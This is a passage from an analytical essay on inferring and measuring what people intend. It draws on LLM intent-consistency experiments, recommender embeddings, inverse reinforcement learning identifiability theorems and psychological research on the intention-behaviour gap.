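This seems wrong for a person who is about to bet on a coin and has no interest in the number. The definition is defensible if only the printed digit matters, since the same digits would satisfy both requests. But people usually care what the answer is about. The user with the product would not accept another firm's analysis just because it contained the same words.

From this definition Kunievsky and Evans derive a test of whether a model understands intent. Let τ(p) be the correct intent label for prompt p, and let π(· | p) be the distribution of the model's responses to it. The model understands intent if, for every pair of prompts,

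τ(pᵢ) = τ(pⱼ) implies π(· | pᵢ) = π(· | pⱼ), and
τ(pᵢ) ≠ τ(pⱼ) implies π(· | pᵢ) ≠ π(· | pⱼ).

Responses should change when a request asks for something different, but not when it is only reworded. Exact equality is too strict, so a relaxed version first scores the responses, which lets "three" and "3" count as the same answer. It then allows the distributions for one intent to differ by a distance of up to ε and requires those for different intents to be more than ε apart.

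The distance here is between sets of answers. The intents themselves have only labels, which are either the same or different, and this causes problems when intents differ by degree. Someone who asks about the tax on an income of £50,000 has a different intent from someone who asks about £50,010, but a good model should give them almost the same answer. It would then fail the test at any reasonable tolerance, because its answers to two different intents would be too close.

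For the experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote estimation questions about transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each question had 12 versions with different values filled in, and each version counted as a separate intent. Kunievsky and Evans produced ten wordings of each version by having it translated through a chain of languages and back into English. Five language models then answered every prompt 25 times, giving almost 1.8 million responses.

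The analysis divides the variation in a model's answers into a share due to intent, a share due to wording, and a remainder. Suppose two wordings of one question get average answers of 10 and 14, and two wordings of another get 30 and 34. The averages for the two intents are 12 and 32, so the variance between intents is 100, and the variance between wordings of the same question is 4. If repeated answers to the same prompt have a variance of 96, the total is 200, so intent accounts for 50% of the variation, wording for 2% and the remainder for 48%.

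In the two smallest models, both from the LLaMA family, intent accounted for about 20% of the variation. In the three larger ones, a LLaMA model and two Gemma models, it accounted for around half. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, which had the most effect on questions about social planning. All five are open models that newer systems have long since surpassed, so the percentages are less interesting than the method.

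A model can score high without giving people what they want. One that always wrote about shoppers when users asked about companies, and vice versa, could get a perfect score, because its answers would be consistent and would change with the request. Kunievsky and Evans present their measure as a complement to accuracy for reasons like this. The researchers also knew every intent in advance because they had put the values into the questions. The experiment is good evidence of how these models respond to changes in a request, but it doesn't show how to find the correct label for a request from a real person.

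### Vectors and plans

Many recommender systems store intent as an *embedding*, a row of numbers that a model learns from data, arranged so that similar items get similar numbers. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example. A language model can reason in writing about what a user's behaviour suggests, but this takes thousands of steps. RecGPT-V3 compresses the reasoning into a handful of learned vectors, which reduces the computation by a factor of 200, according to the report. During training, the model learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the written reasoning from the vectors and the surrounding text, so the system can turn the vectors back into sentences when someone wants an explanation.

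The report calls these explanations faithful, meaning they match the reasoning the vectors replaced. If the system wrongly inferred that a customer was shopping for a child, a faithful explanation would repeat the mistake in plain English. The customer could at least notice the error, which they couldn't do from a row of numbers.

Arithmetic on vectors can also produce intents that nobody has. *Integrating LLM-Derived Multi-Semantic Intent into Graph Model for Session-based Recommendation* (2025) describes a recommender that uses a language model to infer several intents from a session, sorts them into explicit and latent ones, and averages the vectors within each group. Averaging is harmless when the intents are similar. But if someone wants both a horror film and a cartoon for the children, the average lies somewhere in between and could represent a frightening cartoon, which they may not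 want.

Explicit structures keep such wishes apart. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the intent at each turn is a written record of the task and the constraints so far. When the record changes, a simulated user describes the change in a message. The assistant sees the messages but not the record, and its score depends on whether its final answer matches the one the record implies. This arrangement is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a model of decisions in which the decision-maker sees only signs of the true state. As in Peng's experiments, the researchers write the record, so they can identify exactly which constraint the assistant missed.

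Plans add an order of steps and a rule for when to stop. StepWrite, a system in Ram and colleagues' review, splits a piece of writing into subtasks and asks the user about each in turn before it drafts anything. In Cohen and Levesque's formal account, which the review also draws on, an intention is a goal that an agent keeps until it believes the goal has been achieved, has become impossible or no longer matters. A plan can also have a slot for tone that is marked as undecided, so it represents a partial intent better than a point in a space does. But someone has to think of the slots. If the plan has no slot for how bluntly to describe the firm's own weaknesses, the question may not come up until the user has read the draft.

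### A space whose values can be changed

In *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (2024), Deckers, Peters and Potthast showed that researchers can directly manipulate an image generator's internal space. Stable Diffusion, an early image generator, turns a prompt into an embedding and then turns the embedding into a picture. Deckers and colleagues changed the embedding instead of the words. Small changes to the embedding produced small changes in the picture, so a user could gradually shift its style without describing the style.

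One tool shows the user five variations, and the user picks one and chooses how far to move towards it. The program computes a new embedding between the current one and the chosen one, generates a new picture, and the process repeats. Another tool automatically adjusts the embedding to raise a score, such as a prediction of how attractive people will find the picture. Participants in a user study found the methods less tedious than rewriting prompts and often preferred the results. But not every set of numbers in the right format produces a sensible picture. If the overall size of the embedding falls outside a certain range, the picture comes out corrupted.

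A researcher can change an embedding, keep the model's other inputs fixed, and see what happens to the picture. Evidence about people usually lacks this kind of intervention. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the gap by comparing height, which can be changed in this way, with intelligence. Einstein could reach a higher shelf in platform shoes, but nobody has lowered his intelligence and watched his test score fall.

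However, the embedding is part of the image generator, and changing its values does not change the user's intent. The user makes a series of choices between pictures, which may bring the embedding closer to one she already had in mind, or she may be working out what she likes as she goes. The embedding could follow the same path through the space in either case.

### How often systems let users see the stored intent

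If a system stores its interpretation of what someone wants, that person could in principle read and correct it. Ram and colleagues reviewed how systems handle this in papers published between January 2016 and August 2026 at eleven human-computer interaction venues. Their search returned 1,352 records. Two of the researchers screened the titles and abstracts, and both rejected the same 977. They read the remaining 375 papers in full, excluded 182, and added five they already knew, for a total of 198. Both researchers independently coded a random sample of 50 papers, resolved their disagreements, and then divided up the rest.

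The review found that systems rarely represent intent as an object that users can inspect, revise and reuse, though it gives no count. Many systems keep some record of the intent from one turn to the next, but mostly to store or refine it. Stylette and Malleable User Interfaces are among the exceptions. Stylette turns a request about the look of a web page into a list of style settings that the user can check and apply. In Malleable User Interfaces, the representation is an interactive object that the user can reuse later. Systems also rarely guess an intent from behaviour and then show the guess to the user for correction.

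The most common pattern is to translate the outcome a user states into parameters or other instructions that the system can carry out. In almost all of the papers, the system acts on a tentative wish the same way it acts on a firm intention. If the user says that a section on pricing might be nice, such a system may add the section as if she had asked for it.

The review covers research systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and excludes those that accept only fixed commands. It is therefore weak evidence about commercial assistants, some of which may keep records that their makers have not described in print. In research systems, though, users still usually find out how a system interpreted their intent by looking at its output.

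## What words and actions cannot determine about intent

Suppose two users have sent an assistant the same messages for a year. One wants the section on her firm's weaknesses to be blunt and the other wants it to be gentle, but neither has had occasion to show this. The preference is not *identifiable* from the messages, however closely the assistant studies them. A hidden variable is identifiable if each of its possible values would produce different data in the long run, so that enough data would single out the true value.

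*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a bound for cases like this. Let q be the probability that the assistant writes a blunt section after reading the messages. The assistant is right with probability q for one user and at most 1 − q for the other, so for at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Another year of the same messages would not help. The assistant may still do well on average if most users with this history want the same thing. The bound applies only if the two histories are indistinguishable, so it no longer holds if the assistant can ask the users what they want and they answer reliably.

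Most results of this kind come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to infer what someone wants from what they do. Its models represent wants as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. They represent behaviour as a *policy*, which gives the person's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. These models can represent an intent by assigning higher rewards to outcomes that meet its conditions.

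### One behaviour and its many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's rationality, biases and habits. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

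An office worker takes the stairs every morning although there is a lift, and three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly. She may be a good planner who likes stairs, with a reward of 1 for the stairs and 0 for the lift, and who picks the higher reward. She may be a perverse planner who dislikes stairs, with a reward of −1 for the stairs and 0 for the lift, and who picks the lower reward. Or she may be following a fixed habit and have no preference, in which case both rewards are 0 and her planner produces "stairs" whatever the rewards are.

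The general theorem relies on the habit explanation. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce that policy. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function without assumptions about the planner. This holds even if one of the explanations is the real cause of her behaviour, so the problem is separate from Dennett's doubt about whether there is always a fact to find.

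Watching her in more situations would not show which explanation is right. Suppose someone offers her £5 to take the lift and she accepts. The good planner likes the stairs but likes £5 more. The perverse planner dislikes the stairs, dislikes £5 even more, and still picks what she dislikes most. The habit is now "stairs, unless someone pays". Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and all the explanations still fit.

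This makes the problem worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes none of a rational person's choices, so it hardly matters that an observer can't detect it. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer watches a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But here the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, and an assistant that guesses wrong could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose under any reward function. Since behaviour excludes no reward function, the assistant can't rule out that the person has this one.

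### Why preferring simple explanations is not enough

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the explanation people would find sensible, even though the perverse stair-climber seems more contrived than the one who likes stairs.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The habit explanation is only slightly longer than that description, because it adds only that nothing matters to the person. Another short explanation gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does and a planner that picks the highest reward. This sounds sensible when the only behaviour is taking the stairs,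 but over a lifetime it means that she wanted every typing error and every missed train. Any explanation can also be reversed by putting a minus sign in front of every reward and having the planner seek the lowest. The reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour and is barely longer, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

These results hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and all others are very long. Nobody has a settled account of which languages are reasonable, though it is hard to see what would justify choosing that one. The further claim that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the bad ones is a conjecture, supported mostly by the fact that human irrationality is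 intricate. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to include how much of each price was due to the digits.

The argument may seem too strong, because it would also make simplicity useless in physics. A physicist could describe the history of the world without laws, as a list of everything that happened, but that list would be far longer than a few laws and a starting state. In the same way, the shortest description of everything a person would do may be one in which her actions follow from her goals and her way of planning. The "habit" would then contain her goals. This seems right to me as a point about information, but an observer would still have to know which part of the description was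 the goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show that the same action can fit different intentions. Alice holds a full house and can lose only if Bob has four tens, which is unlikely, although he is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because the cards favour her. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading her code might be able to tell whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the variable named "cards" really stood for the cards. If Alice were human, they would have to work out what her brain states stand for.

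In practice, one could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that interpreting her behaviour this way already requires what they call *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. One is that people who can choose freely between two familiar options usually choose the one they like better, which rules out the perverse stair-climber. This assumption is normative because calling a choice a mistake implies that the person should have chosen something else, given what she wants.

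### What a known model of choice leaves open

Suppose the observer does know how the person's wants lead to her choices. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly what remains ambiguous about her wants under the standard models of that link. The simplest model is an optimal agent, who always takes a best action. If the office has stairs, a lift and an escalator, and she always takes the stairs, the observer learns that she likes the stairs best but not how she ranks the other two.

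A noisily rational person reveals more, because she sometimes takes the other options. In the usual model, the probability of an action a is

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

where Q(a) is the total reward she can expect after taking the action and β sets how consistently she picks the better one. With only stairs and a lift, and β = 1, someone who takes the stairs on 73% of mornings must value them about 1 unit more than the lift, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Someone who never took the lift would give the observer no such figure.

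Even so, two changes to her reward function would leave her behaviour exactly the same. *Potential shaping* attaches an arbitrary number Φ to each situation and changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. If γ is 1, for example, she might gain 5 units on reaching the first landing and lose them on leaving it, and she would climb just as often as if the landing meant nothing to her. The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering its average. Suppose the lift comes at once half the time. One person gets 4 units from a lift that comes at once and 0 from one she has to wait for, while another enjoys chatting in the lobby and gets 0 and 4. The lift is worth 2 on average to both of them, so if the stairs are worth 3 to both, they behave identically.

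Neither change affects how the person would rank courses of action in the same environment, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless for an assistant that works only there. But suppose the building installs a faster lift that comes at once 90% of the time. The lift is now worth 3.6 to the impatient person, who should switch, and 0.4 to the sociable one, who should keep climbing. Nobody could have distinguished the two from records of their mornings with the old lift.

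Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in how actions lead to results, however small. Their theorem allows for extreme rewards. For example, rewards of 1,000 and −996 also average 2. If the chance of an immediate lift then rises from 50% to 51%, the value of the lift rises to about 22, or falls to about −18 if the rewards are swapped. Few people have such strong preferences about lifts, so small changes are probably less dangerous in practice than in the theorem.

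Watching people in several environments can help here. In the lift example, each lift speed gives the observer one equation for the two unknown rewards, so two speeds are enough to solve for both. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more generally that if the environments differ enough, what the observer learns will carry over to new ones, even if the reward function is not fully known. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds something similar for mixed motives. Someone may take the stairs for her own sake or to leave room in the lift for a colleague with a bad knee, and an observer has to see her with different groups of people to separate the two motives.

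### When the model of choice is wrong

No real person follows the formula for noisy choice exactly, but Skalse and Abate show that some errors in the model do little harm. An observer who only wants to know which action is best can find out as long as the person takes that action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. To recover her full ranking, the observer can be wrong about β but about nothing else in the formula. A method that assumes a perfectly optimal person tolerates no error.

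Errors about discounting are more serious, because a slightly wrong value for the discount factor γ can make the inferred reward function very different from the true one. A slightly wrong model of how actions lead to results can do the same. Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but the proof relies on people who hardly care about anything, and Skalse and Abate say it would be natural to exclude them.

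Psychologists have also found that people do not discount at a constant rate. A better description is *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) and so favours the immediate present. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it costs 1 unit, exercising costs 16, and the later benefit is worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile beforehand:

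−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once she has bought the membership, the effort of exercising is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so it counts for half. Going to the gym is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. A *naive* person buys the membership and then doesn't exercise. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and doesn't buy it. A *resolute* person buys it and exercises as she planned.

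Even an observer who knows that the person is naive and exactly how she discounts can't tell what she wants. Suppose a second person gets 1 unit of pleasure from owning a membership, slightly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from exercising. Like the first person, she values buying at 1 and, once she has bought the membership, values exercising at −1, so the two behave identically, even if their choices are noisy. But an assistant trying to help each of them achieve what she would want without the bias towards the present should get the first to the gym and leave the second at home. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost every environment, even with unlimited data.

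A person's beliefs are also unknown. The stair-climber may think the lift is broken. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an AI agent's behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world. The paper derives bounds on what the agent might do in new conditions, allowing for what its past behaviour does not reveal.

### What a single prompt cannot carry

Peng's "theorem of irreversible intent loss" concerns a detail that a user leaves out of a prompt, such as who her customers are. It relies on the *data processing inequality*, by which processing an input cannot yield more information about something than the input already contained.

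Let V be the missing detail, X everything the model has to work with (the prompt and what it learned in training), and O its output. The mutual information I(V; X) measures how much X reduces the uncertainty about V. It is 0 if X is no help, and 1 bit if X settles a choice between two equally likely options. The information that X and O together give about V can be split up in two ways:

I(V; X, O) = I(V; X) + I(V; O | X)

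I(V; X, O) = I(V; O) + I(V; X | O)

The model produces O from X, perhaps with some random choices that have nothing to do with V. Once X is known, O therefore adds nothing about V, and I(V; O | X) = 0. The last term, I(V; X | O), cannot be negative. It follows that

I(V; O) ≤ I(V; X)

Peng then assumes that the detail is *private*, meaning that I(V; X) is close to zero at the level of precision the user needs. It follows from the inequality that I(V; O) is also close to zero, so the model can only make a generic guess.

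The mathematics is correct, but the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If the model has no evidence about who the customers are, it can identify them only by luck. The theorem doesn't settle the difficult question of which details are private in this sense. If the user's firm is well known, for example, the model may have learned in training that the firm sells to companies. Peng allows for this, and expects more capable models to guess more of what users leave out.

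The theorem also covers only a single prompt, without a second turn, a search or a memory of the user. If Y is the user's answer to a question, the total information becomes

I(V; X, Y) = I(V; X) + I(V; Y | X)

If her customers are equally likely to be companies or shoppers, a truthful answer to "Who are your customers?" supplies the one missing bit of information, as does a stored profile that records them. A model that asks this question when it can't guess the answer is an improved model. Peng's conclusion that no improvement in the model can fix failures of this kind, because the user caused them by leaving something out, is therefore too strong. And if the user has not yet decided on a detail, there is no value V to lose, so the theorem doesn't apply.

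### Whether an assistant needs to know the whole intent

An assistant choosing between two drafts only needs to know which one the user would prefer, not the user's complete reward function. The results on noisy choice support this, because the ambiguity they leave does not affect how options rank in a familiar environment.

The reply even works for people who are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries different kinds of film before realising that she likes thrillers best. They assume that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time. A recommender that treats her latest choice as her favourite will then do almost as well as she does. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much she likes each kind of film, because many different sets of preferences would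 lead her to settle on thrillers. If thrillers are unavailable one evening, the recommender may have no basis for choosing what to offer instead. The model also assumes that her tastes are fixed, so it doesn't cover someone whose tastes form as she watches.

New options are a problem for assistants in general, because requests tend to call for a document the user has never seen. An assistant could borrow the idea of bounds and check whether all the plausible accounts of what the user wants favour the same draft. It can go ahead without knowing which account is true if they agree, and it has a reason to ask if they don't. The assistant must still assume which accounts are plausible, even though it only needs to rank the drafts, because Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner reverses the ranking of every pair.

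### Speech and shared psychology

An observer can learn more about a person's intent when the person talks as well as acts. If the stair-climber says "I hate these stairs, but my doctor insists", she reveals a conflict that no number of climbs would have shown. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists direct and reliable statements of preference among the things that can separate two otherwise indistinguishable cases.

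However, speech is also behaviour, and a planner could produce any sentence from any reward function. A perverse speaker who likes the stairs would say that she hates them. Speech therefore helps only if people mostly mean what they say. This is also a normative assumption, but a modest one, and much safer than assuming an exact discount rate. It is least reliable when people don't know their own reasons.

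People understand each other well enough to get by, and *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that they regularly infer goals from what others do and say. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone wants and where she is being irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. If an assistant could be given the same assumptions, it could draw the same conclusions.

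How much this would achieve depends on how far the assumptions are shared. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. People also assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Shared psychology is probably enough to dismiss the perverse stair-climber, but people could easily disagree about whether someone who never uses her gym membership is weak-willed or content. It also helps little with details that vary from person to person. Everyone may agree that a user who asks for a competitive analysis wants a useful one, but an assistant can't infer from this who her customers are.

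## Studies that ask people what they intend

Psychologists usually measure an intention by asking about it. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) gives an example in which people read "I intend to engage in physical activity at least five times per week" and mark a point between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". Market researchers ask about purchases in much the same way. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) describes a common five-point scale that runs from "definitely will not buy" to "definitely will buy".

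An intention scale measures how firmly a person has settled on an action that the researcher has already described. To find out whether the user wants an analysis of corporate customers, the researcher would have to think of corporate customers and include them in the question. These scales therefore provide much more information about a person's commitment to a given action than about their intent.

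A single mark also combines a direction, for or against, with a strength. Someone who marks the midpoint may be torn between good reasons on each side, may not care, or may never have thought about the matter before being asked.

### Reliability and validity of the scales

Noise in the ratings accounts for little of the gap between what people say they intend and what they do. Random error makes two measures correlate less strongly than the things they measure, by a factor that depends on how reliable they are:

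r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of intention score × reliability of behaviour score)

Conner and Norman cite a review of health research in which correcting for unreliable measurement raised the average correlation between intention and behaviour from 0.40 to 0.43. The square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities must therefore have been about 0.93. It would be 1 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

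Validity is harder to establish. Borsboom and colleagues' definition makes an intention scale valid if differences in intention cause differences in the marks people make. But a wish to seem healthy, or to be consistent from one questionnaire to the next, could also affect the marks. Conner and Norman report that intention and people's sense of control over the action explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour, but only 20% in objectively measured behaviour. For physical activity, the figures were 26% and 12%. Having the same person fill in both questionnaires probably inflates the self-report figures. Mismatched measures may also explain part of the gap, since some studies ask about five sessions a week and then compare the answers with total energy use.

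A valid measure of intention can also predict behaviour badly. Morwitz gives the example of people who fully intend to replace their car within six months and then lose their job. Their answers were accurate when they gave them. Others have no plan to buy a car until theirs breaks down, though this seems to be less common. For the same reason, the link between intention and health behaviour is weaker among people in more deprived circumstances, who may intend just as sincerely but have less time or money to follow through.

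### How well stated intentions predict action

*Intention—Behavior Relations* (Sheeran, 2002) combined earlier meta-analyses to produce the best-known estimate of the correlation between intention and later behaviour, an average of 0.53. The meta-analyses covered 422 studies and 82,107 participants, according to Prestwich (2015). Intention therefore accounts for about 28% of the variation in behaviour (0.53 squared).

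More recent figures are lower. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined six meta-analyses of studies that measured intention first and behaviour later. Across 465 studies, the average correlation was 0.42, so intention accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation also depends on the behaviour. *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior* gives an average of 0.30 for saving energy, with individual studies ranging from 0.11 to 0.62.

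Even 18% may be an overestimate, because people who exercised last year tend both to say that they will exercise and to do it, so past behaviour alone predicts a good deal. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.22, so intention accounted for about 5% of the variation that past behaviour left unexplained. But this correction may be too large, because if people report their past and later behaviour on the same kind of questionnaire, the two reports share errors, which makes past behaviour look like a better predictor than it is.

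Conner and Norman's 2022 review reports that a little experience with an activity makes people's intentions better predictors of what they do, perhaps because they then know what they are committing themselves to. With a lot of experience, intentions predict less well, probably because habit takes over. For example, a commuter who intends to work from home on Friday may take the train to work as usual.

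### What happens when an experiment changes an intention

Correlations can't show that intentions cause behaviour, so Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group. In each, the treatment strengthened people's intentions, and researchers then measured their behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but did more of the behaviour than only about 64%.

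Some of that 0.36 probably has nothing to do with intention. In 15 other experiments that Webb and Sheeran examined, the treatments barely affected intentions (0.07), but behaviour still rose by 0.20, according to Conner and Norman's 2025 review. A course on healthy eating, for instance, may change what people eat by teaching them to cook, even if it doesn't make them more determined to eat well. Intention rose by 0.59 more in the first group of experiments than in these 15, and behaviour rose by 0.16 more. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different treatments on different behaviours, but it agrees with a later review of 11 experiments on physical activity, in which a rise of 0.45 in intention led to a rise of 0.15 in behaviour.

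McDermott and colleagues (2016) found that intentions rose by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41 in 25 experiments on exercise and diet. But the individual techniques that strengthened intentions had no effect on behaviour.

In all of these experiments the researchers had to change intentions indirectly, with information or persuasion, so none of them isolates intention as a cause. Still, experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more (a correlation of 0.57 in Webb and Sheeran's review), as one would expect if intentions partly cause behaviour. The evidence supports a modest causal role for intentions across groups of people, but it doesn't show that any particular participant went running because of the intention she had reported.

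### Intentions that last

Bratman holds that an intention should be fairly stable, and stable intentions also predict behaviour better. Across seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions had changed little between two measurements and 0.27 among those whose intentions had changed a lot. In a review of 144 factors that might affect this correlation, stability was one of the most consistent, with a significant effect in 10 of 13 tests. Another study found that people who kept the same intention to eat healthily for six months were more likely to have changed their diet in line with it six years later.

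Stability may also explain why other features of an intention seem to matter. In *Does Intention Strength Moderate the Intention–Health Behavior Relationship for Covid-19 Protection Behaviors?*, Conner, Wilding and Norman (2023) asked 503 British adults about eight precautions, such as wearing a mask in public, and surveyed them again two months later. People acted more consistently on intentions that they were certain of and considered important. But this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how stable the intentions were, how much priority people gave them and how much they conflicted with other goals.

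These findings fit the view that some people have made up their minds and others haven't. Another explanation is that some people answer the scale carelessly. Careless ratings would change from one occasion to the next even if intentions stayed the same, and they would predict behaviour poorly. With only two measurements, researchers can't tell whether someone changed their mind or answered carelessly. They would need to ask the same people many times, but the repeated questions might affect those people.

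### Whether asking changes what people do

When researchers asked a group of students whether they intended to exercise, the share who reported exercising two months later rose from 14% to 26%. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) uses this study to illustrate the *question-behaviour effect*, in which asking people about an action influences whether they go on to do it.

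*Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) is the classic demonstration that asking people whether they intend to buy something can change whether they buy it. People who had answered one question about whether they intended to buy a car or a personal computer were later more likely to buy one than people who had not. Repeated questions made people with little intention of buying even less likely to buy. Both effects were smaller among people who already had experience with the product.

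The researchers had not chosen at random whom to ask, which weakened the comparison. They adjusted for demographic differences, but Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi (2007), in *Measuring the Mere Measurement Effect in Non-Experimental Field Settings*, point out that unobserved differences could remain. Suppose 50 of a firm's 1,000 richest customers complete a survey, and 15 of them (30%) then buy something, compared with 235 (about 25%) of the other 950. The survey may have prompted some purchases, or the customers who like the firm may be the ones who bother to answer. In data from a mail-order company, Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi first found that answering a survey increased the frequency of purchases by 15%. After they corrected for who received the surveys and who answered, the estimate became a decrease of 17%. The correction relies on a statistical model that could be wrong, but the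 reversal shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter.

Randomised studies avoid part of this problem. Wood and colleagues combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would have done something anyway, this effect would raise the share to about 61%. But journals tend to publish positive results, and filling in the studies that seem to be missing lowered the estimate to 0.15, which would raise the share to about 57%. Wilding and colleagues (2016) found an average of 0.14, with smaller effects in better-controlled studies.

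The largest recent review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020), combined 43 randomised trials with more than 104,000 participants and found an effect of 0.06, enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 53%. The effect was 0.09 in the 37 trials without a published plan. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans beforehand, which had more than half of all the participants, it was −0.02, with a margin of error that included zero. Miles and colleagues still consider the effect genuine, partly because it was 0.07 in the trials with the lowest risk of bias. Given the registered trials, an average effect near zero seems at least as plausible, although there may still be real effects on particular behaviours.

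The trials may understate the effect on people who think about the question. In many field trials, researchers mail a questionnaire and follow everyone they sent it to, including those who threw it away. This keeps the comparison fair but makes the measured effect smaller.

Psychologists also disagree about how asking a question could affect behaviour. In *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, Morwitz and Fitzsimons gave 285 American students information about five Canadian chocolate bars that the students had never seen in a shop. Each student wrote about why they liked one bar or disliked another. The researchers asked some of them how likely they would be to try a Canadian bar in general, and at the end everyone chose a bar to take away. The general question made students more likely to choose bars they already liked and had in mind, and less likely to choose ones they disliked. This suggests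 that the question brought existing attitudes to mind. But Wood and colleagues found little support in the wider literature for this explanation or the other main ones, such as that people feel uncomfortable when they don't live up to their own predictions.

A question may also shape the intention that a later question is supposed to measure. Conner and Norman describe studies of sports centre use and cervical screening in which people's stated intentions predicted their recorded attendance better if researchers had also asked how much they would regret not going. The prediction improved only when the question about regret came first, so people seem to have considered that regret when forming the intention they then reported.

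The size of the question-behaviour effect doesn't show whether people had an intention before they were asked. A question can change what someone does by reminding her of a firm plan. Someone who has never thought about the matter can make up an answer, forget it and behave as she would have done anyway. Morwitz and Fitzsimons cite several studies in which consumers seem to have formed an intention only when asked for one.

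### What people know about their own reasons

People can correctly report what they will choose and still be wrong about why. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but explained their choices by features such as the knit. None mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost all denied that it had influenced them.

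Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with general theories about what makes people do things. Observers who only read a description of a situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it, and made the same mistakes. This is close to Carruthers's view of self-knowledge, but Nisbett and Wilson made a distinction he does not, between the causes of a choice and the contents of the mind. Their evidence concerned the causes. They accepted that people know a great deal about the contents, including their plans, which an outsider would have to guess. A shopper could know that she intended to buy the fourth pair even if she was wrong about why she preferred it.

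Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their account, people can report what they are attending to at the time, and can remember some of it shortly afterwards. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying two numbers gives a usable record of the steps. But if she is asked why she did something, the question may concern influences she never attended to, and then she can only guess. Few of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, would have been thinking about the order of the stockings. Ericsson and Simon argued that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked questions of this kind.

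Nisbett and Wilson's results still stand after the reply, but they apply to fewer cases. If the user mutters "too chatty" as she reads a draft, she is probably reporting what she noticed, whereas if she explains a week later why she rejected it, she may be inferring her reasons.

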